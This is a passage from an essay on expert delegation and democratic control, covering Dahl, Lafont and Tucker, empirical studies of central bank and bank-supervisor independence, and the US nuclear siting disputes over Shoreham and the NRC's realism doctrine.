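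Dahl's own, harder example is a choice between two nuclear strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if it fails, nearly every American dies. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose experts knew that the chance of avoiding war was 90 per cent under the first strategy and 70 per cent under the second. Expected deaths would then be about 10 and 7.5 per cent of the population. Someone who accepted these figures could still prefer the first strategy because it makes war less likely, or reject it because it risks the end of the country. In reality nobody knows the probabilities, and Dahl thought that experts then have no advantage.

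Dahl also doubted the specialists' technical judgement. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder, as critics had predicted from common sense. In 1982 the warning centre of the North American air defence command still lacked a reliable emergency power supply. Dahl's moral argument does not depend on these cases, which show that specialists make serious mistakes but not that Congress would have done better.

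Kogelmann finds a similar gap in Brennan's competency test. An exam can measure knowledge of economics, and perhaps skill in moral reasoning, but it can't show whether test-takers will act on their moral knowledge, because they can lie about that. Well-informed voters could still choose to seize the property of people who aren't allowed to vote.

In *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, Goldstein argues against the veto using economists' favourite argument for insulating decisions from politics. He draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of how countries became democratic. When the poor threatened revolution, elites could promise to share wealth, but they could break that promise once the threat had passed. Extending the vote made the promise credible because it was hard to reverse. Goldstein argues that a council like Brennan's would return some of that power to the elite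 if its members wanted different things from the median voter. He leaves open how large this effect would be, and no country has tried Brennan's council.

Critics also worry that a government would fill such a council with its supporters. In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons considers this danger overstated and argues that, if it is serious, it counts against many other institutions too. That seems right, since governments can also pack courts and central bank boards, but the comparison is as much a reason to worry about those bodies as a defence of the council.

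Dahl did not extend his case against guardianship to every agency. Under guardianship, the people give up their authority permanently and can recover it only by revolution, whereas a legislature can take back the power it delegates. He considered the abuse of delegated power a serious but separate problem. His point about hidden moral choices still applies to any regulator that decides how much risk other people should bear.

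### Lafont on blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to the inference that citizens have a duty to go along with experts because experts have better judgement. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) criticizes proposals that expect citizens to defer blindly to others' political decisions. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) clarifies that a citizen defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made if she had thought about it with the relevant information.

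Deference is blind when a citizen cannot tell whether the people she defers to share her values. Someone who knows nothing about reactor cooling can reasonably leave it to engineers, without deferring blindly, if she has grounds to believe that they share her aims. But a citizen who cannot tell whether a council shares her values defers to it blindly even if she has excellent evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than she does. Brennan's competency test would not help her judge the council's values. Lafont argues that shared values matter because lawmakers coerce people who have an equal right to make the law. A scientist may ignore views that she considers refuted, but lawmakers owe citizens reasons that engage with their views, even the wrong ones.

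Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, objects that nobody can achieve full endorsement if it means complete consensus, and that people can reasonably rely on others in many ways without doing so blindly. Lafont answers that she does not demand full endorsement and rejects only blind deference. This makes her position easier to defend but less decisive against real agencies, since a public mandate and open hearings usually give citizens some reason to expect an agency's decisions to match their own views. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she also accepts that a wrong decision can be legitimate, and argues that citizens need an effective legal right to contest decisions because they cannot rely on one another's goodwill.

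When an agency overrides a representative assembly, however, the assembly's opposing vote gives citizens a new reason to doubt that the agency is deciding as they would. The agency's defenders then have to explain why the vote is a poor guide to what citizens want on reflection. Paul Tucker offers an explanation that works only for some kinds of decision.

### Tucker's four tests

Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) argues that a legislature should insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if four conditions hold. The legislature must set a clear goal that people can monitor, society's preferences about that goal must be settled, insulation must solve a commitment problem such as time inconsistency, and the agency must not make large choices about distribution or basic values. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tucker adds that insulation works only if officials care more about the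 esteem they earn by keeping to the mandate than about popularity or their next job.

Tucker illustrates the need for a clear goal with monetary policy, contrasting a target such as a fixed annual rate of inflation with a mandate for "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term". Anyone can use published figures to check whether an inflation target has been met, but almost any outcome is consistent with the broader mandate. Even the US Federal Reserve, the standard example of a good delegation, does not fully meet this requirement, because it chose its own inflation target after private discussions with members of Congress. Tucker thinks it should have consulted the public.

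A legislature faces a dilemma when it limits the public's exposure to radiation from a plant. If it caps each person's dose at 1 millisievert a year, it has set the limit itself and left the agency only to enforce it. If it asks for "adequate protection", the agency chooses the dose and nobody can say whether it has met the goal. The legislature could instead specify an acceptable risk of death and let scientists convert it into a dose. Radiation protection bodies commonly assume that the risk rises in proportion to dose, by about 5 per cent per sievert, although this assumption is disputed in the United States. At that rate, 1 millisievert to each of 100,000 people would eventually cause about five deaths. Roughly 20,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so counting deaths could not show whether the agency had kept to the goal. Inspectors can measure doses, but the public would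 have to trust the scientists' conversion from risk to dose.

**Settled preferences.** Tucker observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation. People largely agree about average inflation, but they agree less about how much unemployment to accept in bringing it down, which is what a central bank decides when prices jump. Tucker describes public opinion on the environment as fractured, and opinion on radiation is probably fractured too. People who agree on the number of expected deaths still disagree about whether cheaper electricity justifies those deaths.

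Interest rates are the clearest example of a commitment problem, because a government is always tempted to create surprise inflation. With radiation limits, the temptation depends on the stage of a project. A government might promise strict limits to persuade a town to accept a reactor, then relax them once the plant is running and repairs look expensive. This is a good reason to protect the inspectors who enforce a limit, but a weaker reason to let them set it, because setting a limit involves a disagreement about values more than a promise that someone will want to break.

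Tucker wants the legislature to settle any major distributive effects when it delegates, so that the expert body does not make large distributive choices. He recognizes that monetary policy has distributive effects. When interest rates rise by two points, a household with a variable-rate mortgage of $300,000 pays about $6,000 more a year, and savers gain. He calls the power to create money a latent power of taxation, because surprise inflation moves wealth from lenders to borrowers. A rate decision can meet his test if the gains and losses are by-products of pursuing the target, but a central bank that chose which industries should get cheap credit would fail it.

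Distribution is much more central to the choice of a dose limit. Suppose that halving the limit for those 100,000 people would prevent 2.5 deaths for each year of exposure and cost electricity customers $50 million a year, or $20 million per death prevented. Scientists might discover that the true number of deaths is smaller, or zero, which would matter a great deal, but they could not discover whether the customers ought to pay. US rules have also long allowed nuclear workers fifty times the annual dose allowed for members of the public, a difference that depends partly on a view about what people accept when they take a job.

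Together, the tests would let an insulated central bank set interest rates to meet a target that the legislature had approved. For radiation, they suggest that the legislature, or a body that answers closely to it, should set the acceptable risk on published scientific advice, while an insulated regulator measures doses and enforces the limit. Tucker similarly thinks the US Securities and Exchange Commission is rightly not fully insulated, because it has to trade off competing values.

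### Replies from both sides

Supporters of more power for experts can point out that commitment problems occur throughout government. The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested in the 1990s that other fields, including tax policy, might benefit from a similar arrangement. Tucker answers in The Regulatory Review that citizens know instinctively that they do not want independent agencies to make big choices about distribution or basic values. Brennan is unlikely to accept this appeal to instinct, because he thinks the electorate's instincts are the problem.

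A calculation by Gratton and Edenhofer in ProMarket shows how Tucker's restriction can lower total welfare. Policy A gives sixty voters a benefit of 11 and the other forty nothing, while policy B gives everyone 10. A majority vote selects A, with an average benefit of 6.6. An expert who maximized total welfare would choose B and protect the minority from a large loss. Under Tucker's tests, no independent agency could make that choice, because it is distributive. He would leave it to politicians, and to courts if rights were at stake.

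Tucker's tests also depend on the legislature writing clear mandates. He concedes that members of Congress have strong incentives to write vague ones and let agencies take the blame. A supporter of the veto can fairly question a remedy for careless legislating that begins with the same legislators writing better laws.

Lafont argues that the power to revoke a delegation is not enough to make it democratic. In her example, citizens who authorized a dictator to make every decision would not be living in a democracy merely because they could withdraw the authority later. Tucker relies on the assembly's power to rescind or rewrite a central bank's mandate, but also on the mandate having a clear goal that most people share. Such a goal gives citizens what Lafont requires, a reason to expect that decisions will match their views. People who never shared the goal have less reason to expect this,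 and the reason weakens if opinion changes while the statute stays the same.

Gratton and Edenhofer argue that majorities delegate as insurance against losing office. If so, delegation may not reflect settled preferences, and a later assembly that tries to take the power back may be resisting its predecessors' wishes rather than breaking a promise of its own. Tucker demands cross-party support for delegation to prevent this. That requirement would rule out many delegations that a bare majority could pass.

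Some economists would give the experts still less discretion. Henry Simons argued in the 1930s that broad administrative discretion was "utterly inappropriate in the money field", and Friedrich Hayek wanted officials to apply general rules without choosing among outcomes. If a legislature can state its goal clearly, it might write the formula for interest rates into law and leave the central bank to calculate them. Tucker replies that legislators could explain to a constituent why low inflation is good, but probably could not explain the equilibrium real interest rate on which most such formulas depend, so they would have passed a law they could not defend or supervise. He would have the central bank compare its decisions with one or more published formulas and publicly explain any departures.

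Tucker also admits that there is no neat line between politics and administration, and that what counts as political can be settled only through politics. An agency therefore cannot be the final judge of whether its own decision is technical. If an assembly objects that a new dose limit puts too much risk on one town, the regulator can correct any errors in the figures but cannot dismiss the objection by calling the limit a scientific matter.

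## Statistical studies of independent central banks and financial supervisors

If central bank independence removes a temptation to inflate, countries with more independent banks should have lower inflation. Economists have been testing this prediction for more than thirty years. Because there are almost no recorded overrides to count, they score how well a country's laws protect its central bank from elected politicians, including presidents, finance ministers and legislators, and compare the scores with inflation.

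Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. They found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence appeared to bring low inflation without harming the economy in other ways. Their inflation figures are averages for 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, so each country contributes one data point.

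A correlation across sixteen points can't show what causes what. A public that hates inflation may demand an independent central bank and also punish any government that lets prices rise. The correlation would then reflect the public's attitude rather than the effect of the statute. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, made a similar argument about banks and other financial firms, which lose from inflation and lobby against it. He built an index of how effective their opposition was likely to be. A country scored higher if its banks could combine different kinds of financial business, if someone other than the central bank supervised them, and if it had a federal constitution. It scored lower if its legislature was split among many parties.

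In 17 OECD countries between 1950 and 1989, a rise of one standard deviation in Posen's index was associated with inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. When he controlled for the index, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. Statutes may have no effect unless a powerful group defends them. Alternatively, the index may measure actual independence better than the statutes do, in which case independence could still lower inflation. Posen also questioned whether inflation could be kept low without economic harm, citing studies in which reducing inflation led to greater job losses where central banks were more independent.

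Exchange rates also complicated these studies, because a country that fixes its currency to the dollar largely imports American inflation, regardless of its central bank law. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists the mixing of fixed and floating exchange-rate periods among the objections to the studies, along with doubts about how researchers turn legal wording into numbers.

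### Reforms in 155 countries

From the late 1980s many countries rewrote their central bank laws, which let researchers compare the same country before and after a reform. This comparison removes the influence of a country's constant traits, such as a long-standing dislike of inflation. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) used an index that scores the central bank laws of 155 countries from 0 to 1 from 1972 to 2023. They counted 348 reforms that raised independence and 95 that lowered it. The average score rose from 0.49 in the 1970s to 0.69 after 2018.

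Their main interest was in how the effect builds up. In its simplest form, the kind of model they used is

πₜ = a + ρπₜ₋₁ − βIₜ

where π is inflation, I is the independence score and ρ is the share of one year's inflation that carries over into the next. A one-unit rise in independence lowers inflation by β in the first year and eventually by β / (1 − ρ). If β is 1 and ρ is 0.8, inflation falls by 1 point at first, by 1.8 points after two years and by 5 points in the end. If ρ is 0.9, the final effect is 10 points, so a small error in estimating persistence makes a large difference to the long-run result. Athanasopoulos and colleagues therefore also estimated inflation in later years directly, with a separate regression for each year after a reform, and found similar effects.

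The study estimates that moving from the lowest quarter of the index to the highest would eventually lower annual inflation by about 3.7 points in an advanced economy and 10.3 points in a developing one. Average inflation in the study's developing countries was 9.3 per cent on its normalised measure, so a 10.3-point reduction is possible only where inflation started high.

High inflation before a reform is another reason for caution. Governments often reform their central banks after prices have risen fast, and unusually high inflation tends to come down anyway. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also pressed borrowing countries to reform their central banks, usually together with other changes that lower inflation. Athanasopoulos and colleagues address this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the part of a reform's timing that some outside influence explains. The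 method helps if that influence affects inflation only through the reform, which is difficult to guarantee.

*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a 2025 European Central Bank working paper by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, examines how a reform might work by measuring "excess" money growth, the growth of the money supply minus the growth of real output. Reforms that raised independence restrained this excess, but the full effect took ten years. The effect was stronger in democracies and in countries with flexible exchange rates or high public debt. The debt result makes sense because a heavily indebted government has the most to gain from inflation.

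These two studies share an author, an index and a sample of 155 countries, so they do not independently confirm each other. Jung and colleagues also note that the link between money and inflation has weakened in recent decades, particularly in advanced economies, so slower money growth is better evidence of lower inflation in Latin America in the 1980s than in Europe now. Still, a central bank law that stays in force for ten years probably restrains inflation in countries where it was high. The evidence that it would do much for a rich country with moderate inflation is weaker.

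### Choosing the governor instead

Central banks' legal independence has kept rising. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites a count in which 35 reforms after 2016 increased it and 7 reduced it, though it also notes that research by Garriga finds numerous reductions over the past two decades. But a government that can no longer instruct its central bank may still be able to choose who runs it.

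Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They rated each new governor's independence from the government based on personal ties, such as earlier government jobs, friendships and family links, and on how the international press described the appointment. They also used the opinions of 262 academic economists, out of 587 they had asked.

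Ioannidou and colleagues found that the reforms failed to make appointments less political, in rich and poor countries alike. When a country both protected its governor from interference and gave the bank the freedom to set monetary policy, appointments became more political. They call this a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of control look for another. The pattern was weaker in countries that were joining the EU or borrowing from the IMF, where outsiders were watching.

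They also tested the result with an instrumental variable, the spread of reforms through a country's region. A neighbour's new law may encourage a government to copy it, but should not directly affect whom that government appoints. The result held. However, neighbours can share political trends as well as laws. A wave of populism, for example, could lead governments across a region to appoint politically connected governors.

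A one-standard-deviation increase in a governor's independence was associated with inflation 0.46 points lower and a chance of a sovereign debt crisis 4.1 percentage points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that political appointments may not cause these problems, because governments may make such appointments when inflation and debt are already high. Hindsight may also have biased the ratings. Economists had to judge how independent a governor had looked on appointment, sometimes decades earlier, and those who remembered a bad record may have been more likely to recall the appointment as political.

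Investors' reactions to the announcement of a new governor avoid the problem of hindsight because they come before the governor has done anything. In the 11 days around an announcement, government bonds returned 0.12 per cent more for each additional standard deviation of independence. The effect is small, but it suggests that investors expected political appointees to behave differently.

In the IMF working paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) followed economies after 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They first set aside changes that followed the normal rules and drew no press reports of government displeasure or favour. All three then read news coverage of the rest, removed the changes they agreed were due to personal scandals, and classed the remainder as politically motivated.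 In India in 2016, for example, Raghuram Rajan left after public attacks on him, without the two-year extension that every governor in the previous two decades had received.

They then compared what happened after a political change of governor with what happened in other countries over the same period, adjusting for each economy's earlier path. After the announcement, short-term interest rates fell, inflation and expected inflation rose, and growth picked up. The effects were stronger when the new governor was unorthodox, meaning that he or she favoured unconventional tools and was willing to coordinate with the finance ministry. In those cases, forecasters' long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years. Those expectations did not move when the government chose an orthodox governor for political reasons.

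Long-term expected inflation exceeded the central bank's target by about 1 percentage point in countries where most changes of governor were political, and by more than 2 points where political changes were the norm. Bolhuis and colleagues found no such relationship with scores for legal independence.

In four emerging economies, at least three-quarters of the changes of central bank governor were politically motivated, while most advanced economies had no such changes. The results may therefore not apply to a country like Canada. The political changes also had different motives. In 2015 Argentina's incoming president, Mauricio Macri, forced out a governor he considered unqualified, which was political but not obviously an attempt to get looser monetary policy. A government that replaces its governor may also raise spending, which could increase growth and inflation even if monetary policy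 stayed the same.

### Nixon and the price level

A politician can also pressure a governor who stays in office. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, measured this pressure using the daily schedules of American presidents from Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 to Barack Obama in 2016. He found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials, 92 per cent of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 such contacts and Bill Clinton had 6.

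Contacts alone do not show pressure, because a recession may lead a president both to call the chair for advice and the chair to cut interest rates. Drechsel needed a period when the contacts were mainly political, and chose the second half of 1971. Nixon was preparing for re-election and believed that tight money had helped cause his defeat in the 1960 election. He met Arthur Burns, whom he had appointed as chair, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. White House recordings and Burns's private diary leave little doubt that Nixon was demanding faster growth in the money supply.

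Whether Burns gave in is less certain. Before the November 1972 election, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than the committee adopted. After the election, 12 of 17 dissents were for easier policy. Christina and David Romer had earlier estimated that the Fed eased in the last quarter of 1971 by over 1.5 points more than economic conditions warranted. But Burns never admitted in his diary to changing policy for Nixon. Robert Hetzel has argued that Burns saw forces such as union power, not monetary policy, as the root of inflation, which would explain the easy money even if he did not give in to Nixon.

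Drechsel's model is a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on the past values of all the variables. The changes that these past values fail to predict in a given quarter come from a mixture of shocks, and a researcher needs assumptions to separate them. Drechsel assumes that a political pressure shock raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices at first. He also assumes that this shock did more to increase contacts in late 1971 than all the other shocks combined. He keeps only the versions of the equations that satisfy these assumptions and examines what they imply for later years.

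| Variable | What Drechsel assumes | What he estimates after a shock of 10 extra contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts between president and Fed | They rise in the first quarter | They return to normal after about two years |
| Interest rate on three-month Treasury bills | It falls in the first two quarters | It is about 1 point lower after a few quarters |
| Price level | It rises in the first two quarters | It is about 4 per cent higher after several years |
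| Real output | Nothing | No clear change |
| Government spending and the deficit | Nothing | No clear change |

The short-run rise in prices is therefore an assumption. Drechsel found that prices remain higher for years after the assumption stops applying, but this result depends on his reading of 1971. When he drops the condition about Nixon, the estimated effect on prices is spread widely around zero after three quarters.

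The best-known estimate is that half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, would leave prices about 7 per cent higher after a decade, or roughly 0.7 per cent a year. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in six months. Half of that is 17, which is 1.7 times the 10-contact shock in the table. Multiplying that shock's 4 per cent effect on prices by 1.7 gives 6.8 per cent. The calculation assumes that all 17 contacts involved pressure and that the effect is proportional to the amount of pressure. American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so most of that inflation must have had other causes.

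The estimate is also imprecise. Drechsel relies mainly on ranges with a 68 per cent probability of containing the true effect, and these lie wholly above zero only at some horizons. The price effect is weaker when he leaves out the years before 1951, when the Fed had less formal independence. It is about as strong as in the main estimate when he adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second episode, so the result does not depend only on the Nixon episode. To check whether the suspension of the Bretton Woods exchange rate system in 1971 could explain the effect, he estimates a general inflation shock from that year without the data on contacts, and finds that it raised prices only briefly.

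In the same model, an ordinary interest rate cut of equal size raises output by about 2 per cent after two years, and its effect on prices disappears within a few quarters. Drechsel thinks pressure has worse effects because people notice it. Economists' forecasts of inflation rise by about 4 points in the five or six years after a pressure shock, compared with about 1 point after an ordinary cut. When he considers only pressure that also increased newspaper coverage, the effect on prices roughly doubles for the same fall in interest rates.

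Drechsel finds no gain in output, whereas Bolhuis and colleagues find faster growth after a political change of governor. Drechsel studies mostly private pressure in the United States, while Bolhuis and colleagues study public replacements, largely in emerging economies. A short boom is consistent with the theory of inflation bias, and Bolhuis and colleagues find no change in long-term growth expectations.

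Drechsel's data end in 2016, before Donald Trump's attempt to dismiss the Fed governor Lisa Cook led to *Trump v. Cook*. A count of meetings would also miss much of the more recent pressure. In his first term, Trump criticized the bank on Twitter, but the Fed chairs' calendars show only nine contacts with him.

### Bank supervisors and bad loans

Bank supervision is closer to safety regulation, because supervisors try to stop banks from taking risks that could ruin the banks and damage everyone else. Governments have a reason to interfere, because easy lending can produce a boom before an election while the losses arrive later.

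Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, in *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?*, scored the laws of 98 countries between 1999 and 2019. Their index covers who appoints and removes the head of the supervisory agency, how long the head serves, and whether the government must approve the agency's rules and budget. They compared the scores with the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay at about 2,500 banks in 69 countries. Sowerbutts (2025), in *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, reports that a one-unit rise in the index was associated with a 0.4 percentage point lower share of these loans. A standard index of central bank independence showed no such relationship. This is unsurprising because the central bank does not supervise banks in about a third of countries.

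The World Bank's *Does the political independence of banking regulators and supervisors improve financial stability?* reports that the result held for large and small banks and for state-owned and private ones, and was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor. However, independence could backfire where supervisors had very extensive powers. Capture by banks may explain this, because the index measures independence from politicians, not from banks.

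An earlier draft (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) used a different method and found that banks' share of bad loans was about 2.8 percentage points lower in the year after a reform that increased the supervisor's independence. This figure is not comparable with the later version's 0.4, which is the effect of a one-unit change in the index. The draft's roughly 35,000 annual observations of banks make the evidence look stronger than it is. All the banks in a country share the same law, and the sample averaged fewer than three reforms a year, so the conclusion rests on about fifty reforms. Banks also lent less after a reform, which hurt people and firms that wanted to borrow.

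When Fraccaroli and colleagues replaced their index of supervisory independence with other researchers' measures, the effect was no longer significant. They argue that the older indexes measure other things, such as whether courts can hold supervisors liable for their decisions. They may be right, but a result that appears with only one index needs more confirmation. Jordana and Rosas studied banking regulators in 81 countries and concluded, in *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making* (2014), that the benefits of independence depend largely on the political context.

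The 2020 draft also describes how much practice can differ from the law. The IMF judged that Turkey's bank regulator had strong legal independence but that the government had several ways to influence it. In Australia, Parliament may disallow the banking regulator's standards. This counts against the regulator's legal independence, but the IMF assessed its actual independence favourably in 2019 because Parliament had never used the power. As with the unused reserve power over Australia's central bank, the lack of use does not show whether the regulator avoided rules that Parliament would have rejected.

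### Rating the decisions themselves

Bad loans depend on recessions, house prices and many other things outside a supervisor's control. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, tried to measure the quality of an agency's work instead. They studied competition authorities, which act against cartels and harmful mergers, in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They measured quality using star ratings from the Global Competition Review. Its editors base the ratings on data, their own judgement, and a survey of lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities.

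Koop and Hanretty scored each authority's legal independence on 18 provisions, such as the head's term and protection from dismissal. They scored its accountability to politicians separately, on 11 provisions such as a duty to send parliament a budget or annual report. More independent authorities had higher ratings, as did those with more staff and wider powers. Greater accountability did not improve the ratings, nor did it strengthen the effect of independence, though Koop and Hanretty had expected it to.

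There are large exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had low legal independence, yet its rating rose from 4 to 5, the highest in the sample. Mexico's authority had the highest legal independence after a 2013 reform, but a rating of 3. The raters were also mostly professionals who appear before these authorities. They are well placed to judge an economic analysis, but may not know whether consumers ended up better off.

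Koop and Hanretty left out authorities that were part of a ministry, so their study compares more independent agencies with less independent ones and cannot show that an agency does better than a minister. It is better evidence on whether a legislature must choose between independence and accountability. Authorities' scores for the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.16, so many countries have evidently required an agency to explain its decisions without controlling those decisions.

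### Why rare disasters are harder

People mainly fear that weak bank supervision will lead to a banking crisis, not a higher share of bad loans. The 2020 draft used bad loans partly because a list of crises leaves out those that supervisors prevented. Sowerbutts says that systemic crises were too rare to test whether independence makes them less frequent, so the researchers could only test whether it limits the damage once a crisis has begun. Bad loans seemed to rise less under independent supervisors, but this result was less robust than the main one.

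A rough calculation shows why it is hard to detect whether independent supervision reduces banking crises. Suppose that a country has a 4 per cent chance of a crisis each year and that independent supervision cuts this to 3 per cent. If 98 countries were split equally between those with and without independent supervision and followed for 21 years, the expected number of crises would be about 31 in the first group and 41 in the second. That gap of 10 is hard to tell from chance, because the standard deviation of the difference is about 8.5. Detecting a real effect would be harder still, since crises spread from country to country, as they did in 2008.

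Inflation is much easier to study than crises because every country produces a new figure every year. Athanasopoulos and colleagues had about 1,470 annual figures for advanced economies, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. If the years were independent, a difference of 1 point between two halves of that sample would be nearly four times its standard error. The true ratio is smaller because each year's inflation depends heavily on the previous year's, but the data still contain far more information than a list of crises.

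Now suppose that a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a country each year, and that a good regulator halves that chance. In the same 98 countries over the same 21 years, the chance of no disaster in either group would be about six in seven, and good and bad regulators would then have identical records.

Researchers who study such risks have to rely on earlier signs, such as inspection findings or near misses. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) describes the case for independent regulators as a chain from legal independence to actual independence, then to decisions and outcomes. Using earlier signs adds a link to this chain, because researchers also have to show that fewer near misses mean fewer disasters.

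## Nuclear siting disputes: the regulator against local and state legislatures

Disputes over where to put reactors and their waste are too rare for statistical study. But the losing side usually sues, and the court records document the dispute from the first vote to the end. The United States has the fullest records because its law divides the decision between a federal regulator and the states.

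### Safety for the regulator, economics for the states

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under federal licence. In 1976 California's legislature barred new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a working way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law displaced the ban, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The Court held that the federal government alone regulates radiation safety, while the states decide whether they need another power station, what kind to build, how to use the land and what customers pay.

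The court wrote that a state ban based on safety "falls squarely within the prohibited field". California's ban survived because the state said its concern was economic. Without a disposal site, storage pools could fill up and force reactors to close, leaving customers to pay for idle plants. About 8,000 tonnes of spent fuel had accumulated by then. Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) reports that the country still has no permanent repository, so the concern was reasonable.

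Pre-emption, also at issue in the debate over state AI laws, can therefore depend on the reason a legislature gives. Two states could pass the same ban, one citing costs and the other safety, and only the first ban would survive. This division of authority also fits poorly with Tucker's tests, under which elected politicians should choose how much risk is acceptable. Congress set the general standard for reactors, but a state legislature has no say over it, even though its residents bear the risk.

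### Suffolk County stops planning

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the Shoreham reactor in April 1965, at an expected cost of $65 million to $75 million. Suffolk County, which covers the eastern part of Long Island, supported it at first. In 1970 the county executive urged federal officials to license construction. Work began in 1973, and in 1978 the county approved a general plan for radiation emergencies. *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, describes what happened next.

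In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Congress responded in 1980 by requiring an emergency plan for the area around a plant before the NRC could license it to operate. Suffolk County agreed in 1981 to write the plan for LILCO, but withdrew in 1982, citing a conflict of interest, and drafted its own. After public hearings, the county legislature resolved in February 1983 that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and ended emergency planning. The vote was 15 to 1, according to Newsday. The county and its supporters considered a quick and safe evacuation impossible because Long Island is narrow and people living east of the plant could leave by road only by driving back past it.

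LILCO (1983) told the NRC's licensing board that the legislators had rejected the work of their own planning department and did not understand the subject. One had asked whether Shoreham's fuel came in high octane, regular or unleaded. The company added that the county's consultants had never said planning was impossible. It argued more broadly that if a county's refusal could block a licence, any local government could also close a working reactor by declining to plan for it, and the decision could change with every election. This was one side's brief, but the point about stability has force, because the county had cooperated for twelve years before changing its mind. However, legislators who know nothing about reactor fuel may still know the county's roads well.

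### The drill and the two rulings

LILCO then wrote its own plan, several thousand pages long. In February 1985 a state court ruled that a private company had no authority to carry out the public functions the plan gave it. In August the NRC's licensing board refused the operating licence because the plan was inadequate without the county's participation.

The NRC still wanted to test the plan, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which grades such exercises, scheduled one for 13 February 1986. In December 1985 the county legislature made it a crime to play county officials in a drill it had refused to approve. Offenders faced up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. The NRC, which was then more independent of the president than it is now, voted 3 to 2 to go ahead.

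Three days before the drill, which needed more than 1,800 LILCO employees, a federal judge barred the county from enforcing the law. He found that the law would obstruct the NRC's fact-finding and that the county had given no reason for it other than safety. The county had said it was protecting its police powers, but the judge treated this as a continuation of the county's 1983 finding that the plant was unsafe. California had avoided this problem by giving economic reasons.

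The county's refusal to plan fared better. In *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. County of Suffolk* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that Suffolk "simply has refused to cooperate", which federal law allowed. The county could withhold its police and buses from the plan, but it could not punish people for rehearsing the plan without them.

### The realism doctrine

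The 1980 law provided for a refusal like Suffolk's. If no state or local plan met the NRC's guidelines, the agency could accept a "State, local, or utility plan" that gave reasonable assurance of public safety. But a utility cannot order an evacuation or command the police, so the NRC had to judge what the governments that had refused to take part in planning would do in an accident.

In July 1986 the commissioners overruled their licensing board with what became known as the realism doctrine. Under it, the NRC presumes that state and local officials will do their best to protect people in a real emergency, and that they will generally follow the utility's plan, which the NRC called "clearly superior to no plan at all". The NRC wrote the doctrine into its rules in 1987, adding that a government could rebut the presumption that it would follow the utility's plan, for example by offering an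 adequate plan of its own.

Massachusetts, New York and several towns challenged the rule, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled against them in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States* (1988). Nobody seriously disputed that officials who had opposed a plant would still try to help if it had an accident, and the judges thought it common sense that they would use the only plan available.

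It is harder to say whether state and local governments could help effectively. Police who have never rehearsed a plan may carry it out badly, or there may be too few of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the challengers, raised the issue of resources, but the court said it was not properly before it. FEMA had warned the NRC in October 1985 that a drill without state and local governments would not give FEMA enough evidence to find reasonable assurance. The rebuttal suggested in the rule was also useless to Suffolk, which believed that no adequate plan could exist, although the court said other rebuttals were possible.

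The challengers also argued that evacuation was outside the NRC's expertise, since the agency's specialists knew about reactors. The court replied that statute determines which subjects an agency counts as expert in. Expertise in this legal sense does not imply that the NRC knew more than Suffolk about traffic on Long Island. The court decided only whether the presumption was reasonable, not whether it was true.

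### A licence for a plant already given up

By then New York State had turned against Shoreham as well. In July 1986, three months after the Chernobyl accident, the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that could take over LILCO and close the plant. Suffolk had also sued LILCO for racketeering, alleging that it had lied to state regulators to obtain higher electricity rates. The Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989) reports that the suit threatened to bankrupt the company and that the proposed settlement included $400 million in rate reductions.

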